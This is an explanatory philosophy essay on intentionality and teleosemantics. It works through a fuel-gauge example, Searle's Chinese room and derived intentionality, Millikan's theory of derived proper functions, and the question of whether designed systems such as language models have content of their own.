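# Derived Proper Functions and Content Inherited from Designers' Intentions

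## What content, function and misrepresentation are

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A sailor's belief that icebergs are dangerous is about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). Words, maps, photographs and instrument readings have intentionality too. Despite its spelling, the term has little to do with intending to act. An intention to finish an article by Friday is about something, but so are beliefs and fears, and Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, warns against giving intentions any special place among them.

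Since the 1980s philosophers have disagreed over whether a designed machine can have intentionality of its own, or only the borrowed kind that a map has. Much of the disagreement is about what a thing's function is, and whether a thing made for a purpose gets its meaning from its maker's purpose. Ruth Millikan coined the term "derived proper function" for a function that a product has because its producer was supposed to achieve some further effect by making it. The dispute now extends to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People build these models for definite purposes, but nobody writes out their inner workings line by line.

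### The fuel gauge

A car's fuel gauge is a simple example. In the traditional design, a float rests on the petrol in the tank. As the level falls, the float sinks, an arm attached to it changes the resistance of an electrical circuit, and the needle on the dashboard moves towards "empty". The needle's position therefore covaries with the amount of fuel, meaning that different amounts regularly go with different positions.

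The content of a state or sign is what it represents to be the case, and so what would make it true or false. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, distinguishes what a reading is about from how it represents that thing. For example, a gauge's reading is about the tank and represents the tank as half full, so "half full" is the reading's content.

If the float jams halfway up while the engine burns the rest of the petrol, the needle points to half when the tank is empty, and the reading is false. Philosophers call this misrepresentation, and many of them regard the capacity for it as essential to representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. If a mental symbol applies to all cats and to nothing else, then anyone who applies it to a dog, or to a crumpled paper bag blowing down the street, is making a mistake.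 If no use of the symbol could be a mistake, there would be no reason to say that it meant cats in particular.

Correlation by itself does not allow for mistakes. Stich (1990) explains why in *Building Belief*, a commentary on Dretske's work. In Dretske's sense, one state "indicates" another when the first would not have occurred without the second, as smoke indicates fire. So if the position of a fuel gauge's needle indicates half a tank, there is half a tank. When the float jams, the needle stops indicating how much petrol there is, rather than indicating the wrong amount.

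Correlation still cannot explain error if we look only at what usually happens. On this view, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory and Robert Cummins discusses in a 1989 chapter, *Covariance II*, the needle at the halfway mark means whatever reliably puts it there. Half a tank of petrol does, but so does an empty tank with a float jammed halfway up. The needle therefore means "half full, or else empty with a jammed float", which is true when the float is jammed. Any apparent error can be reinterpreted in this way as a correct report of something more complicated. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

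The needle of a working fuel gauge correlates with the petrol level, the height of the float and the current in the gauge's wire, so correlation alone does not settle which of these it represents. Dretske writes that the construction of the device and the laws governing it clearly reveal what it indicates, but they reveal the link with the current as clearly as the link with the petrol. The gauge represents the petrol level because people put it in the car to show that level. Dretske's definition allows for this, since it counts something as a representational system only if its function is to indicate how things stand with something else. Because a thing can fail to perform its function, function also makes misrepresentation possible, which correlation alone does not.

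Misrepresentation differs from malfunction, which is a failure caused by a defect in the device. When a car is parked on a steep hill, the petrol may run to the end of the tank where the float sits, so that the fuel gauge shows more fuel than there is, even though no part of it is defective. Conversely, a gauge with its float jammed at the halfway point gives a true reading whenever the tank is half full.

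Appealing to function creates a difficulty, because someone has to say what the function is. Stich imagines a dog whose owner, usually kind, beats it when he comes home drunk. The drunken owner fumbles with the lock, and the dog learns to hide in the basement when it hears the fumbling. The brain state that now sends the dog downstairs occurs with the sound of fumbling, with the owner's being drunk and with a beating if the dog stays put. Stich can find no way to decide which of these it is the state's function to indicate. The question is easy to answer for the gauge, because one can ask the people who made it.

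### Two ideas of function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Most people would call the pumping its function and the noise a by-product. One way to justify this distinction is to ask why hearts exist. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise made no difference, so only the pumping helps explain why there are hearts today. Philosophers call an effect that explains a thing's presence in this way its selected-effects function.

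Larry Wright gave an early version of the idea in the 1970s: the function of X is Z when Z results from X's being there, and X is there because it does Z. This formula is too loose. When a man grips an electrified pole, his grip lets the current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go, so by Wright's test the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Later versions therefore require a history of selection. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan requires that the item come from a line of copies that has lasted because the trait produced the effect in earlier members while competitors without the trait did less well. She calls such functions "proper" in the old sense of a thing's own.

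Because a thing's history determines its function, it can have a function that it cannot perform. In Millikan's example, a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. A function can also be one that is rarely performed. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, even though nearly all sperm die without reaching one. Millikan also distinguishes two ways an item can fail to perform its function. It may be malformed, like the deaf ear, or it may be well formed but lack the conditions that helped its ancestors succeed. Neither kind of failure implies blame, since on this account saying that an ear is supposed to enable hearing is a claim about its ancestry.

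The other idea of function does not depend on ancestry. Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of a larger system, where the person doing the explaining picks the capacity. Millikan illustrates these role functions with the cycle of rain and evaporation that keeps lakes and rivers full. Clouds have the role of producing rain in that cycle, but this is not their purpose, and a cloud that doesn't rain has not malfunctioned. The roles change with the capacity chosen. A washing machine cleans clothes, but it also warms the room and rattles the dishes in the cupboard, and an engineer could analyse how its parts contribute to the rattling. Heart sounds also have a role function, because they contribute to a doctor's capacity to detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope, even though they never increased fitness.

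Selected effects and role functions are compatible, and Millikan thinks biology needs both. The heart's pumping, for example, is a selected effect and also plays a role in circulation. But role functions alone cannot explain error, because they describe what parts are disposed to do and set no standard that the parts could fail to meet. A real machine can depart from its circuit diagram, which might seem to be a counterexample, but Millikan replies that the diagram shows how the designers meant the machine to work. The standard comes from the design, and an analysis of the machine's actual dispositions would not have supplied it.

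A fuel gauge fits Wright's formula as well as a heart does. The gauge is there because it shows the fuel level, and the heart is there because it pumps blood. But the explanation for the gauge involves the thoughts of engineers, who thought about petrol and wanted drivers to know how much they had. A philosopher who hopes to explain aboutness in terms of functions cannot start with functions of that sort, since they presuppose thoughts that are about something.

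### Original, intrinsic and derived intentionality

The needle may mean "half full" because drivers read it that way, but this explanation relies on the driver's thought that the tank is half full, which is itself about the tank. If that thought is about the tank only because a further thought interprets it, the further thought needs an interpreter too, and so on without end, which leaves unexplained how anything comes to be about anything. Papineau makes this argument using an English sentence about Elvis Presley visiting Paris, whose meaning depends on what English speakers think when they understand it. He concludes that some states must have meaning without the help of other meaningful states.

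The regress proves only that if there is any meaning at all, some of it does not come from an interpreter's thoughts. It leaves open which things have meaning of that kind, including whether machines do.

Three terms mark the distinctions that the debate needs:

- *Original intentionality* is aboutness that no other thing's aboutness produced.
- *Intrinsic intentionality*, John Searle's term, is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's interpretation.
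- *Derived intentionality* is aboutness that a thing has only because minds gave it that meaning, as with words and maps.

Dennett and Haugeland give an encyclopedia as an example of derived intentionality. It contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device that people designed for their own use. If its text were put into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might take the machine for a thinking partner, but on the usual view the machine's meaning would still be a by-product of how people use it. Dennett and Haugeland say that many people find this reasoning persuasive, but that it is not really an argument.

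Writers often use "original" and "intrinsic" as if they meant the same thing. Dennett and Haugeland, for example, write "original or intrinsic". Papineau explains original intentionality as meaning that a state has without being interpreted. This definition concerns what the meaning depends on now, and is closer to "intrinsic" as defined above. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead explains original intentionality as intentionality that does not derive from other intentionality, which concerns where the meaning came from.

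Content can be intrinsic without being original. Suppose an engineer builds a robot whose inner states are meant to represent obstacles and steer it round them, and those states go on representing obstacles after everyone who knew of the robot has died. Their content is intrinsic because it needs no interpreter, but it is not original because it came from the engineer's plans. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could build such a robot, but the description makes sense, so showing that a machine's content came from its makers is not enough to show that the content still depends on them.

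One school traces original intentionality to conscious experience, a position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) sets out in detail. Papineau and Millikan trace it to functions that arise without anyone's purposes. In Papineau's version, interpretation still matters, but it consists in acting rather than having a further thought, so the regress never starts. One vervet monkey alarm call makes other monkeys look up. The call means "eagle" because looking up benefits them when an eagle is near, and it would mean "eagle" even if passing clouds set off most of the calls.

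### How engineers make a language model

A large language model is a neural network whose parameters, a very large set of numbers, turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The parameters start out random. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers run the network over trillions of words of existing text, and an algorithm called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The score at this stage depends on matching the text, whether or not the text is true. In fine-tuning, engineers continue training on a smaller collection of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and each gets a score from human raters, from a second model trained to predict their ratings, or from an automatic check,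 such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The algorithm then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. People choose the texts, the examples and the scoring method, but not the parameters, and they usually cannot tell in advance what a given part of the network will end up doing.

An online essay, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, describes the resulting chain: gradient descent optimised the model, people optimised gradient descent, and evolution optimised people. A fuel gauge also has engineers and evolution behind it, but the engineers decided what each part of the gauge was to do, whereas a long run of automatic corrections settled most of that in the model. It is an open question whether this difference lets a designed AI system acquire content of its own, or whether everything it means still derives from people, as the gauge's reading does. How to classify a language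 model's false statements depends on the answer. A gauge that reads "half full" over an empty tank is in error because its job is to show the fuel level. Deciding what kind of failure a chatbot's false statement is, or whether it is a failure at all, requires knowing what the model's job is and where that job came from.

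## Searle's claim that computers have only the meaning people give them

The Chinese room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle, is the best-known argument that computers have only the meaning people give them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) aimed it at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but readers can tell that he didn't, and Schank's program could answer such questions too. Searle used the term "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such a story.

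### The Chinese room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters purely by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script (background information about restaurants), a story and some questions. They call the rules a program and the characters he hands out answers. With practice his answers become as good as a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. The argument runs as follows:

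1. A computer running a program manipulates symbols according to rules that deal only with their shapes.
2. Searle follows the same rules in the room, so he runs the program as fully as any computer could.
3. Searle understands no Chinese.
4. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, Searle would understand it.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Critics often attack step 4. They argue that Searle is only one part of the set-up, and that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that nothing in the system lay outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. The computer scientist Michael Dyer replies in *Intentionality and Computationalism* that one brain might then house two minds, and that the English speaker's ignorance would not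 show whether the other mind understood Chinese. In his example, scientists discover that a tiny, intelligent creature controls all our neurons by following a book of instructions, with no idea what it is doing. We would hardly conclude that we had never understood English. The example shows that an operator's ignorance does not rule out understanding in the system they operate, but it gives no reason to think that the room understands anything.

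Near the end of the article, Searle also concludes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...". If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the computer prints "4", but it has no idea that the numeral means four, or means anything. The programmer and the reader use the numeral to stand for a number. Searle's claim that the meaning of a computer's symbols comes from people needs an account of how people give meaning to things.

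### How people give meaning to sounds and marks

Searle gave that account in *Intentionality* (1983), where he treats what a speaker means as a development of more basic mental states that need no language. Klawitter reports in *Intentionality of perception* that, on Searle's view, language depends logically on the intentionality of the mind.

Suppose a woman says "It's raining" and believes it. Her belief is true if it is raining and false if it isn't, and it has those truth conditions because it is that belief. The noise she makes is only a movement of air. She confers the belief's truth conditions on it by intending the noise itself to be true if it is raining and false if it isn't. A singer who practises the vowels of the same sentence makes the same noise without that intention, and so says nothing about the weather. A lie still means something because the liar has the intention, even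 without the belief.

In *The Construction of Social Reality*, Searle (1995) describes giving a thing meaning as giving it a special kind of function, that of representing. When he sketches an American football play, one circle stands for the quarterback because he lets it.

The account fits a sketch more easily than a computer's output. When an adding machine totals a long column of figures, it may print a number that nobody has thought of as the total, so nobody has a belief whose truth conditions the printed digits could inherit. The digits must get their meaning from people's general conventions for numerals. Searle can accept this, because he holds that a French sentence derives its meaning from the people who use the language.

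### Intrinsic, derived and as-if intentionality

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), uses three sentences about thirst to separate real intentionality from borrowed intentionality and from mere appearance:

- **Intrinsic:** "I am now thirsty." If this is true, the speaker has a feeling of thirst, and the feeling has intentionality because it involves a desire to drink.
- **Derived:** "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'." The French words really do have that meaning, but only because of the people who use them. The same string of letters could have meant something else, or nothing.
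- **As-if:** "My lawn is thirsty." This is a figure of speech. The lawn is in a condition in which a person would be thirsty, but it has no desire for water.

As-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, and Searle doesn't object to as-if talk so long as people don't take it literally. The words on a computer's screen have derived intentionality, but saying that the computer "knows" something is as-if talk, like saying that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature.

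Searle also uses the division to argue against people who credit machines with beliefs because the machines behave as if they had them. Everything follows the laws of nature, so everything behaves as if it were following rules. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. If that were enough for having a desire, stones would have desires and the whole universe would be mental.

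The stone example shows that having intentionality must differ from merely seeming to have it, but it doesn't show which is true of a particular machine. Searle's categories also fit some cases badly. He describes intrinsic intentionality as part of the biological nature of humans and certain animals, and derived intentionality as the result of somebody else's uses or attitudes. The robot whose inner states go on steering it round obstacles after everyone who knew of it has died fits neither description. It isn't an organism, and nobody uses or interprets its states any more, but they still match the positions of real obstacles. Searle would presumably call its intentionality as-if, but his definitions give no reason for doing so. Daniel Dennett attacks the intrinsic category instead, arguing that evolution designed human beings and that their meaning is therefore derived too.

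### Does borrowed meaning follow from the Chinese room?

Even if the Chinese room shows that running a program is not enough for understanding, it doesn't follow that a computer's symbols have only the meaning people give them. A program that is insufficient by itself might still give a machine content of its own when combined with something else, such as sensors or a history of learning. Content also requires less than understanding does, since a fuel gauge's reading is about petrol even though the gauge understands nothing. Searle therefore has to rule out the other possible sources of content in a computer, which he tries to do in his answers to two objections.

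The robot reply, which Searle attributes to researchers at Yale, proposes putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera and limbs. Its symbols would then have causal connections with the things they are supposed to stand for. Searle points out that this concedes that thinking is more than symbol manipulation. He then imagines himself in the robot in place of the computer. Some of the Chinese characters he receives come from the camera, and some he hands out move the robot's legs, but he knows none of this. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

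This answer works only if content has to be available to whoever is handling the symbols. Someone who thinks that content depends on causal connections, or on what a state is for, will say that a character can represent a wall because of how it relates to the camera, the wall and the robot's legs, even if the man doesn't know about those relations. Searle thinks the man's ignorance matters because he holds that every intentional state, even an unconscious one, must in principle be accessible to consciousness. If he is right, causal connections alone cannot give a robot intentional states. But the thought experiment relies on this separate thesis about consciousness and does not prove it.

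In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. The objection is that if the machine doesn't understand the story, it is hard to see how the speaker does. Searle replaces the computer with a man who operates a huge system of water pipes. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, and the man looks up which valves to open when Chinese characters arrive. The correct answers come out, but Searle thinks that neither the man, nor the pipes, nor the combination of the two understands Chinese. He concludes that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not what matters about them, their power to cause intentional states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

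### What "causal powers" means

Searle holds that brains produce intentionality through their biology, much as plants carry out photosynthesis, and that anything else that produces it must have causal powers equal to the brain's. He accepts that something without neurons, or something that isn't alive, could in principle think. Martians might have minds made of different stuff, he says, and whether other chemistry would work is a matter for experiment. In 1992 he considers a patient whose doctors gradually replace the whole brain with silicon chips. He thinks it empirically absurd, but not logically impossible, that the chips could keep the patient's mental life going.

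Searle does not rule out artificial minds. He writes that if engineers could build a machine with a nervous system sufficiently like ours, it could obviously think. Its thoughts would be intrinsic in his sense even though people had designed it, so his reason for denying intrinsic meaning to today's computers is not that people designed them.

The phrase "causal powers" also doesn't identify the powers in question. Searle says his view trivially implies that other thinking things would need powers equal to the brain's. This is trivial because it identifies those powers only by what they produce, so nobody can use it to inspect a computer and find them missing. The Chinese room doesn't provide a way to do this either, since it concerns what a program contributes and not what a particular machine's circuits can do. In 1992, Searle admits that he cannot prove his computer is unconscious, though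 he is quite confident that it is.

### Whether functions depend on observers

By the 1990s Searle had a more direct argument that computers depend on people for their symbols. Preston sets it out in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*. Alan Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that prints 0s and 1s, but anyone who opens a real computer finds only electrical states. Someone has to decide that a high voltage counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and the opposite choice would work equally well. So a computer handles symbols only relative to people who treat its states as symbols. In 1980 Searle had assumed that computers at least follow rules for manipulating symbols, but he now withdrew that assumption.

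Preston accepts that somebody must have made the assignment but thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong name for the result. Whether a device is a computer depends on what its makers did, and nobody has to be watching it or thinking about it now.

Even with this correction, the argument doesn't show that a computer's states have only the content people give them. Searle accepts that human beings run any number of programs, under some description, and still have thoughts of their own. If describing a brain's states as 0s and 1s doesn't stop them from having content, the same could be true of a machine's states.

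In 1995 Searle extended the argument to all functions. An object is a screwdriver only because people made it, use it or regard it as one. He includes the functions of natural organs such as hearts, which pumped blood long before anyone thought about them. He accepts that the pumping, and its effects on survival, are facts of nature. But he argues that people who call pumping the heart's function are adding a value of their own, because they take survival to be good. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, he writes, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be better.

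If Searle is right, no theory can explain content by appeal to function, because the functions of hearts, eyes and brains would depend on people's thoughts, just as a fuel gauge's does.

Defenders of selected-effects functions reply that the history of selection is a fact whether or not anyone observes it. People who worshipped thumping might breed animals for loud hearts, but they could not change which effect of hearts had helped the animals' ancestors survive. Weber, in *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, notes that these functions are as objective as the selection history behind them. He adds that biologists may look for functions because they value survival, but that this doesn't make their findings true.

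Weber himself defends functions differently, arguing that a statement about function is incomplete until someone specifies a goal state. For instance, the heart's function with respect to blood circulation is to pump. Once the goal is specified, the statement is true or false regardless of what anyone values. This answers the charge that functions are subjective, but it is less help to a theory of content, because the same organ has different functions relative to different goals, as with Cummins's role functions. A theory of content needs a way to determine which function counts when a state misrepresents, and a selection history can provide one without anyone choosing a goal.

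Searle raises three objections to the selection account. He argues that it ties the meaning of "function" to a theory of how hearts reproduce, although the heart would still have the function of pumping blood if that theory were false. This objection has little force against Millikan, who offers "proper function" as a technical term and not as an analysis of ordinary speech, and Searle grants that nobody could object to that use. He also objects that spreading germs would be a function of colds, since colds exist because they spread germs. A defender can accept something close to this, because traits of the virus that cause sneezing may well have the function of spreading the virus, which benefits the virus at the patient's expense.

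Searle's remaining objection, which is more serious, is that blind causes cannot explain why we speak of hearts as diseased or malfunctioning, or as better and worse. The selection account supplies a standard that a heart can fail to meet, but the standard carries no value and gives nobody a reason to care. Searle thinks this leaves out what is essential to function. A theory of content raises the narrower question of whether such a standard is enough to make a state false when it fails to match the world. Millikan and Papineau think it is, and the fact that people value survival doesn't prove them wrong.

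Biologists and philosophers still disagree about the selection account on other grounds. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, says it is widely considered the most promising way to explain functions in natural terms, but discusses recent objections, including one based on the point that natural selection comes in degrees. Even if these objections fail, the account shows only that functions with a suitable history are independent of people's purposes. It does not show this for the functions of artifacts such as fuel gauges and computers.

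## Millikan's theory of derived proper functions

Ruth Millikan's definition of "proper function" covers artifacts as well as organs. She introduced the term in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) because she wanted one term for what hearts, tools, words, customs, animal signals and beliefs have in common. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough version of the definition. A thing has a "direct" proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that performed that function and it exists partly because they did. It has a "derived" proper function if something made it and the maker was supposed to bring about a certain effect by making things like it. The maker can be a person, but it can also be a mechanism in a chameleon's skin, a bee's nervous system or whatever forms beliefs in people.

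### Copies and direct functions

A heart has the direct function of pumping blood because it descends from hearts that pumped. Copying doesn't have to involve genes, since speakers also copy words from other speakers. In one of Millikan's examples, a child pronounces "sin" like "thin". The child has mispronounced "sin" rather than correctly pronounced "thin", because "sin" is the word the child copied. Resemblance without this kind of history is not enough. A piece of driftwood shaped like an oar is not an oar, and scratches that a glacier left on a rock are not the word "green", even if they look like it.

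Because Millikan defines functions by history, her theory implies that if molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would have no function. When the double scratched an itch, the scratching would have no purpose. Many people find this hard to accept. Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the chemist's definition of water as H2O, and that imaginary cases are the wrong way to test it. Nothing nearly as complex as the double has ever appeared without a history of selection. On her view, then, a thing's present abilities are very good evidence that it has functions, but do not give it functions.

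### The chameleon

Selection sometimes favours a mechanism because it produces a relation between two things rather than a fixed result. Millikan compares such a mechanism to an adding machine, which returns 237 one time and 257,000 another. The machine does the same thing both times, since each result is the sum of the numbers somebody entered.

Her main example is the mechanism that rearranges the pigments in a chameleon's skin. Its function is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on, and Millikan calls a function of this sort a relational proper function. (The example assumes that the colour change is camouflage, though it may also, or instead, serve to signal to other chameleons.)

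When the chameleon sits on a brown branch, the mechanism is supposed to turn the skin brown. Turning the skin brown is an adapted proper function because it is what the relational function requires in the present circumstances. It lapses when the chameleon moves to a green leaf. "Adapted" here does not refer to evolutionary adaptation. If none of the chameleon's ancestors ever sat on exactly this shade of brown, the adapted function is new, even though the relational function it derives from is very old.

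Millikan calls the resulting brown colouring an adapted device. Its function is to hide the chameleon from predators. This function can't be direct if no chameleon has had exactly this colouring before, because then the colouring isn't a copy. The function is derived from that of the pigment mechanism, which was supposed to hide the chameleon by colouring its skin.

Learning can produce derived functions in the same way. A young sea otter learns what to eat from its mother, and the mechanisms for this learning have the relational function of getting the pup to eat whatever she eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires an inner state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. A pup whose mother eats abalones acquires a state with a different function, although evolution gave both pups the same mechanisms.

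### A dance that no bee has danced before

A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance corresponds by a fixed rule to the direction of the nectar, and the bees that watch fly off in that direction. Suppose a bee finds nectar to the southeast, where none of its ancestors found any, and performs a dance that no bee has performed before.

Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, sets out a three-part definition that shows what this dance is supposed to do. Let *m* be the dance-making mechanism and *m\** the new dance. Let F1 be the making of the dance, and F2 some further effect, such as sending other bees southeast. The dance has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

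1. **The mechanism *m* has both F1 and F2 as proper functions.** The bee's mechanism has the relational function of making dances that match the location of nectar. With nectar to the southeast, it has the adapted function of making this particular dance. It also has the adapted function of sending other bees southeast.
2. **The mechanism performs F2 by first performing F1.** The mechanism gets the other bees to fly southeast by making a dance for them to watch. Functions that don't form a series of this kind are not passed on. A duck's feathers keep it warm and also keep it afloat, for instance, but they don't do one by doing the other.
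3. **The mechanism produced *m\** in a way that at least approximates to the "Normal" way of performing F1.** "Normal" is Millikan's technical term, and it refers to how the mechanism's ancestors made dances when they succeeded. The bee made its dance in that way, although the direction was new.

The mechanism and the dance therefore have different functions:

| Task | Functions of the mechanism | Functions of the new dance |
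|---|---|---|
| Making a dance | Relational: make a dance that matches the nectar's location. Adapted: make this dance | None |
| Directing other bees | Relational: send them to the nectar. Adapted: send them southeast | Derived: send them southeast |
| Supplying the hive | Direct: bring in nectar | Derived: bring in nectar |

A waggle dance that points in a new direction still has the function that waggle dances have always had, which is to make other bees fly in whatever direction corresponds to the dance's form. Millikan therefore treats talk of adapted and derived functions as a convenient way to describe how old relational functions operate in new circumstances.

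### Normal conditions and defective products

A Normal explanation describes how a thing's ancestors performed its function when they succeeded, and Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation has to mention. Millikan capitalizes the word because Normal conditions need not be average ones. For mice, they are the conditions in which the dispositions of mice actually helped them to survive. She imagines that someone has thrown every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space. If normal conditions for a mouse were the conditions that mice are in on average, Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would now be to explode. Nor are Normal conditions those in which a mouse would do best, since those would include a world without cats.

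Roloff's third condition requires only that a dance be made in approximately the Normal way, so a defective dance can still have a function. Suppose a bee with a damaged nervous system finds nectar to the southeast but performs a dance that corresponds to due south. Its mechanism made this dance in nearly the way its ancestors made theirs, so the dance still has the function of getting other bees to the nectar, though it fails to do so. If the definition required a perfectly Normal origin, the faulty dance would have no derived function. False beliefs are possible for the same reason. Roloff argues that if people formed all their beliefs in a fully Normal way, all those beliefs would be true.

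The faulty dance has conflicting functions. Its maker was supposed to send the other bees southeast, but a waggle dance of that form is supposed to send them south. The theory allows such conflicts, and here the conflict corresponds to an error in the dance, which directs bees to a place with no nectar.

Neither Millikan nor Roloff says how close the approximation has to be. A poisoned bee that twitches at random has presumably not danced at all, while a bee that is a few degrees out has danced badly, but the definition gives no way to tell where one case ends and the other begins. Millikan accepts borderline cases and says that they arise when a producer has partly failed. But the vagueness affects exactly the cases the theory most needs to handle, since how it treats any product of a faulty maker depends on the word "approximates".

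### How producer and consumer fix content

A heart has a function but isn't about anything, so content requires more than a function. As Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain in *Millikan and Her Critics*, Millikan adds a mechanism that produces a representation and another, the consumer, that uses it. A representation that works like a statement stands for a condition that has to hold if the consumer is to do its job in the Normal way.

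For example, a beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers take cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that hear it are the consumers. Taking cover protected the consumers' ancestors only when there was danger, so the slap represents danger, and a slap when there is no danger is false.

A beaver's slap doesn't represent oxygen, even though beavers also need oxygen to flee. The slap's time and place are supposed to vary with those of danger, not with anything about oxygen. Millikan calls such a systematic correspondence a mapping rule. The bees' mapping rule pairs every possible dance angle with a direction, so even a new dance has a content, in this case that there is nectar to the southeast.

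Other representations work more like commands. The function of a desire is to get its consumers to bring something about, and its content is whatever they are supposed to bring about. Millikan thinks that a beaver's slap and a bee's dance are each both a statement and a command, whereas humans have separate representations for these roles, namely beliefs and desires.

Millikan gives the consumer more weight than the producer in determining content. Suppose someone concludes from mistaken evidence that Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief was formed in the wrong way, but it is true, and if the person wants to talk to Dennett, it will guide them as well as a better-founded belief would.

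This emphasis on the consumer has some odd consequences. Paul Pietroski describes a creature that responds to dawn light with an inner state. By Millikan's theory the state means "no predators this way", although only the light sets it off. Millikan replies that there is nothing strange about representing something that didn't cause the representation, since beliefs about the future do this too. She thinks the case seems odd partly because the content is attributed to the whole creature when it belongs only to some part of it.

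Relational functions also help explain how people can think about things that played no part in their evolution. Roloff suggests that humans have mechanisms whose relational function is to form a concept of whatever a person has just come across. When someone first hears about democracy, the adapted function of these mechanisms is to form a concept of democracy, and the resulting concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies.

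The philosopher of biology Justin Garson doubts in a 2019 book that derived functions can explain thoughts about things like communism. He argues that a bee can represent new locations by varying the parts of its dance, but that this method can't extend to representing communism. Roloff replies that this limitation is specific to bees, whose dances vary only in what they represent about the location of nectar. A mechanism with a less restricted relational function could represent a wider range of things. This shows that derived functions can in principle explain thoughts about communism, though Roloff claims only that people plausibly have the required mechanisms.

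### A tool that nobody has built before

Suppose that a woman wants to get her son's kite out of a tree. She thinks of a long pole with a sprung hook at the end, unlike any existing tool, and makes one. The pole isn't a copy of anything, so it has no direct function. On Millikan's theory it still gets a function, by way of the woman's intention:

- **The mechanism for forming intentions.** People combine beliefs and desires to form intentions, and then act on them. The mechanism that does this has a relational function, because the intention it should produce depends on what the person wants and believes.
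- **The particular intention.** Since the woman wants the kite and believes that a hooked pole would reach it, the mechanism has the adapted function of producing an intention to make such a pole. The mechanism is supposed to get the kite down by means of that intention, so the intention has the derived function of getting the pole made and the kite down. Its function therefore coincides with its content, as Millikan holds that the functions of intentions do.
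- **The finished tool.** The intention guides the woman's hands as she makes the pole, and it is supposed to bring the kite down by means of the pole. The pole therefore has the derived function of bringing down the kite.

The pole has this function even if the hook snaps at the first pull. Millikan makes the same point about a can opener that was designed on a totally new principle and doesn't open cans. It doesn't resemble any working can opener, so resemblance can't make it a can opener. If other people copied the pole, the copies would also acquire a function from their copying history, and this function could conflict with what a particular maker intended.

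### Derived functions and borrowed content

Derived proper functions are easily confused with derived intentionality, the borrowed aboutness of maps and words. The woman's own belief that the kite is stuck shows the difference. None of her ancestors had a belief about that kite, so natural selection can't have favoured the belief, and its functions must be derived from those of the mechanisms that formed it. On Millikan's theory, the same is true of every new human belief. If having only derived functions made a thing's content borrowed, the content of all these beliefs would be borrowed, and it would be hard to say from whom. So the fact that all of a thing's functions are derived doesn't show that its content is borrowed.

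Someone who rejects Millikan's theory, as Searle does, can still hold that human thoughts get their content from consciousness and that a computer's states have no content of their own. But this separate argument doesn't rely on the computer's functions being derived.

Being designed also doesn't count against a thing's having content. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan (2021) argues that anything that behaves rationally was designed to do so, either by natural selection or by something that natural selection designed. If its behaviour looked rational only by accident, there would be no reason to expect it to keep looking rational. She concludes that anything with beliefs and desires must have been designed.

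An argument from derived functions to borrowed content therefore needs a further premise about how the thing got its functions. An obvious candidate is that it got them because someone else represented its purpose. The fuel gauge has its function because of an engineer's thoughts about petrol, whereas the mechanisms that form human beliefs got theirs from natural selection, which doesn't represent anything.

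This premise depends on a distinction that Millikan (2021) draws in *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*. She calls a purpose intentional only when an animal pursues it by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or its goals. One purpose of blinking is to keep sand out of the eye, but an animal can blink without any idea of this. If a friend's smile trains someone to blink more often, the blinks acquire the purpose of making the friend smile, even if the person never thinks of it. So a thing can acquire a new purpose without anyone representing it.

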